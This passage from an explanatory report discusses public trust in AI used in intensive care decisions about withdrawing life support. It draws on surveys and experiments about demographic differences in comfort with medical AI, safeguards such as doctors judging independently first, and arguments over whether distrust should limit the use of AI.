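Having the doctor judge before seeing the AI's prediction may improve both trust and decisions. The German participants found this reassuring, and Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make their own assessment first. It takes more time, and a hospital would have to make sure that doctors did it. If a doctor had already seen the prediction, telling families that the doctor had judged independently would gain their trust by misleading them.

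### Whether distrust should limit the use of AI

Some of the public's distrust is well founded. Bracic and colleagues accept that distrust may be warranted because medical AI can be biased, perform badly or lack proper governance. Richardson's participants worried about errors in their medical records and about doctors becoming dependent on AI. Both worries have some support, since some DNR orders in Erie contradicted patients' wishes and wrong AI suggestions have misled radiologists. On this view, hospitals should limit AI until they have fixed the weaknesses, and it would be a mistake to campaign for more trust.

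The opposing view is that distrust can deny patients better care. Bracic and colleagues warn that some patients may avoid care that involves AI, and that insisting on a clinician limits what AI can do where clinicians are scarce. In focus groups described in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, some participants questioned whether human decisions are more transparent or reliable. They thought AI might notice early signs of failing treatment that people would miss. An intensive care patient with an unusually pessimistic doctor could similarly benefit from a second prognosis from a well-tested AI.

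The argument about scarcity is weaker for withdrawing life support, because intensive care already requires doctors and the decision is seldom urgent. Patients would therefore lose little if AI were not allowed to make the decision. Public distrust is a better reason for that restriction than for stopping doctors from consulting a well-tested model, which could harm patients more, particularly in a small hospital where no second intensivist is available.

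### Who is most wary, and what carries over to withdrawal

Women and older people tend to be less comfortable with medical AI. A 2023 survey of 600 adults in Florida measured comfort on a scale from 8 to 32 (Witkowski, 2024). With other characteristics held constant, women scored about 3.0 points lower than men, and a 65-year-old would score about 2.6 points lower than a 25-year-old. People with a four-year degree scored 1.4 points higher than those without one, while race and political party made no clear difference.

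Women in the rash experiment also trusted AI visits less overall, but responded to the safeguards much as men did. Safeguards might therefore increase women's trust without closing the gap with men. In Chen and Cui's experiment, learning that the doctor used AI put people off regardless of age, gender, education or party, though the effect was smaller among those who often used AI themselves. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who are already comfortable may use it more.

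In Germany, people who rated their health as worse than average were less bothered by AI making decisions alone. Intensive care patients are often old and very ill, and age and illness seem to affect opinion in opposite ways. Their relatives, who may have to speak for them, could be younger and healthier. None of these samples is a good guide to what families facing this decision would think.

Kühne and colleagues found almost the same attitudes to AI in diagnosis and in treatment planning, which is some reason to expect the results to apply to withdrawing life support too. But their scenarios didn't specify an illness or involve an irreversible step. Dina and colleagues plan to show 300 Romanian adults four scenarios in which AI has a growing role in planning facial surgery. Their results should show whether acceptance declines steadily or drops sharply once the AI plans the operation itself,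 though planning surgery is very different from withdrawing life support.

People probably care less about an AI's accuracy in decisions to withdraw life support than in diagnosing a rash, because even an accurate prognosis doesn't settle whether the patient would accept the life it predicts, while a correct diagnosis does settle what the rash is. In the coma experiments, greater accuracy raised approval only slightly, which is consistent with this. A doctor's independent judgement and good evidence of the patient's wishes might reassure families more than greater accuracy would.

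People may also follow medical advice that they do not fully trust if it seems the safer choice. In the first German experiment, an AI's suggested diagnosis lowered trust but did not clearly change whether people would follow the doctor's advice. Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that people wanted to be on the safe side, and cite a study in which people trusted AI less than doctors to read mammograms but would still have a biopsy if it recommended one. For most families, the safer choice in intensive care is to continue treatment. They might therefore accept an AI's advice to wait but reject its advice to withdraw treatment, even if they trusted it equally in both cases.
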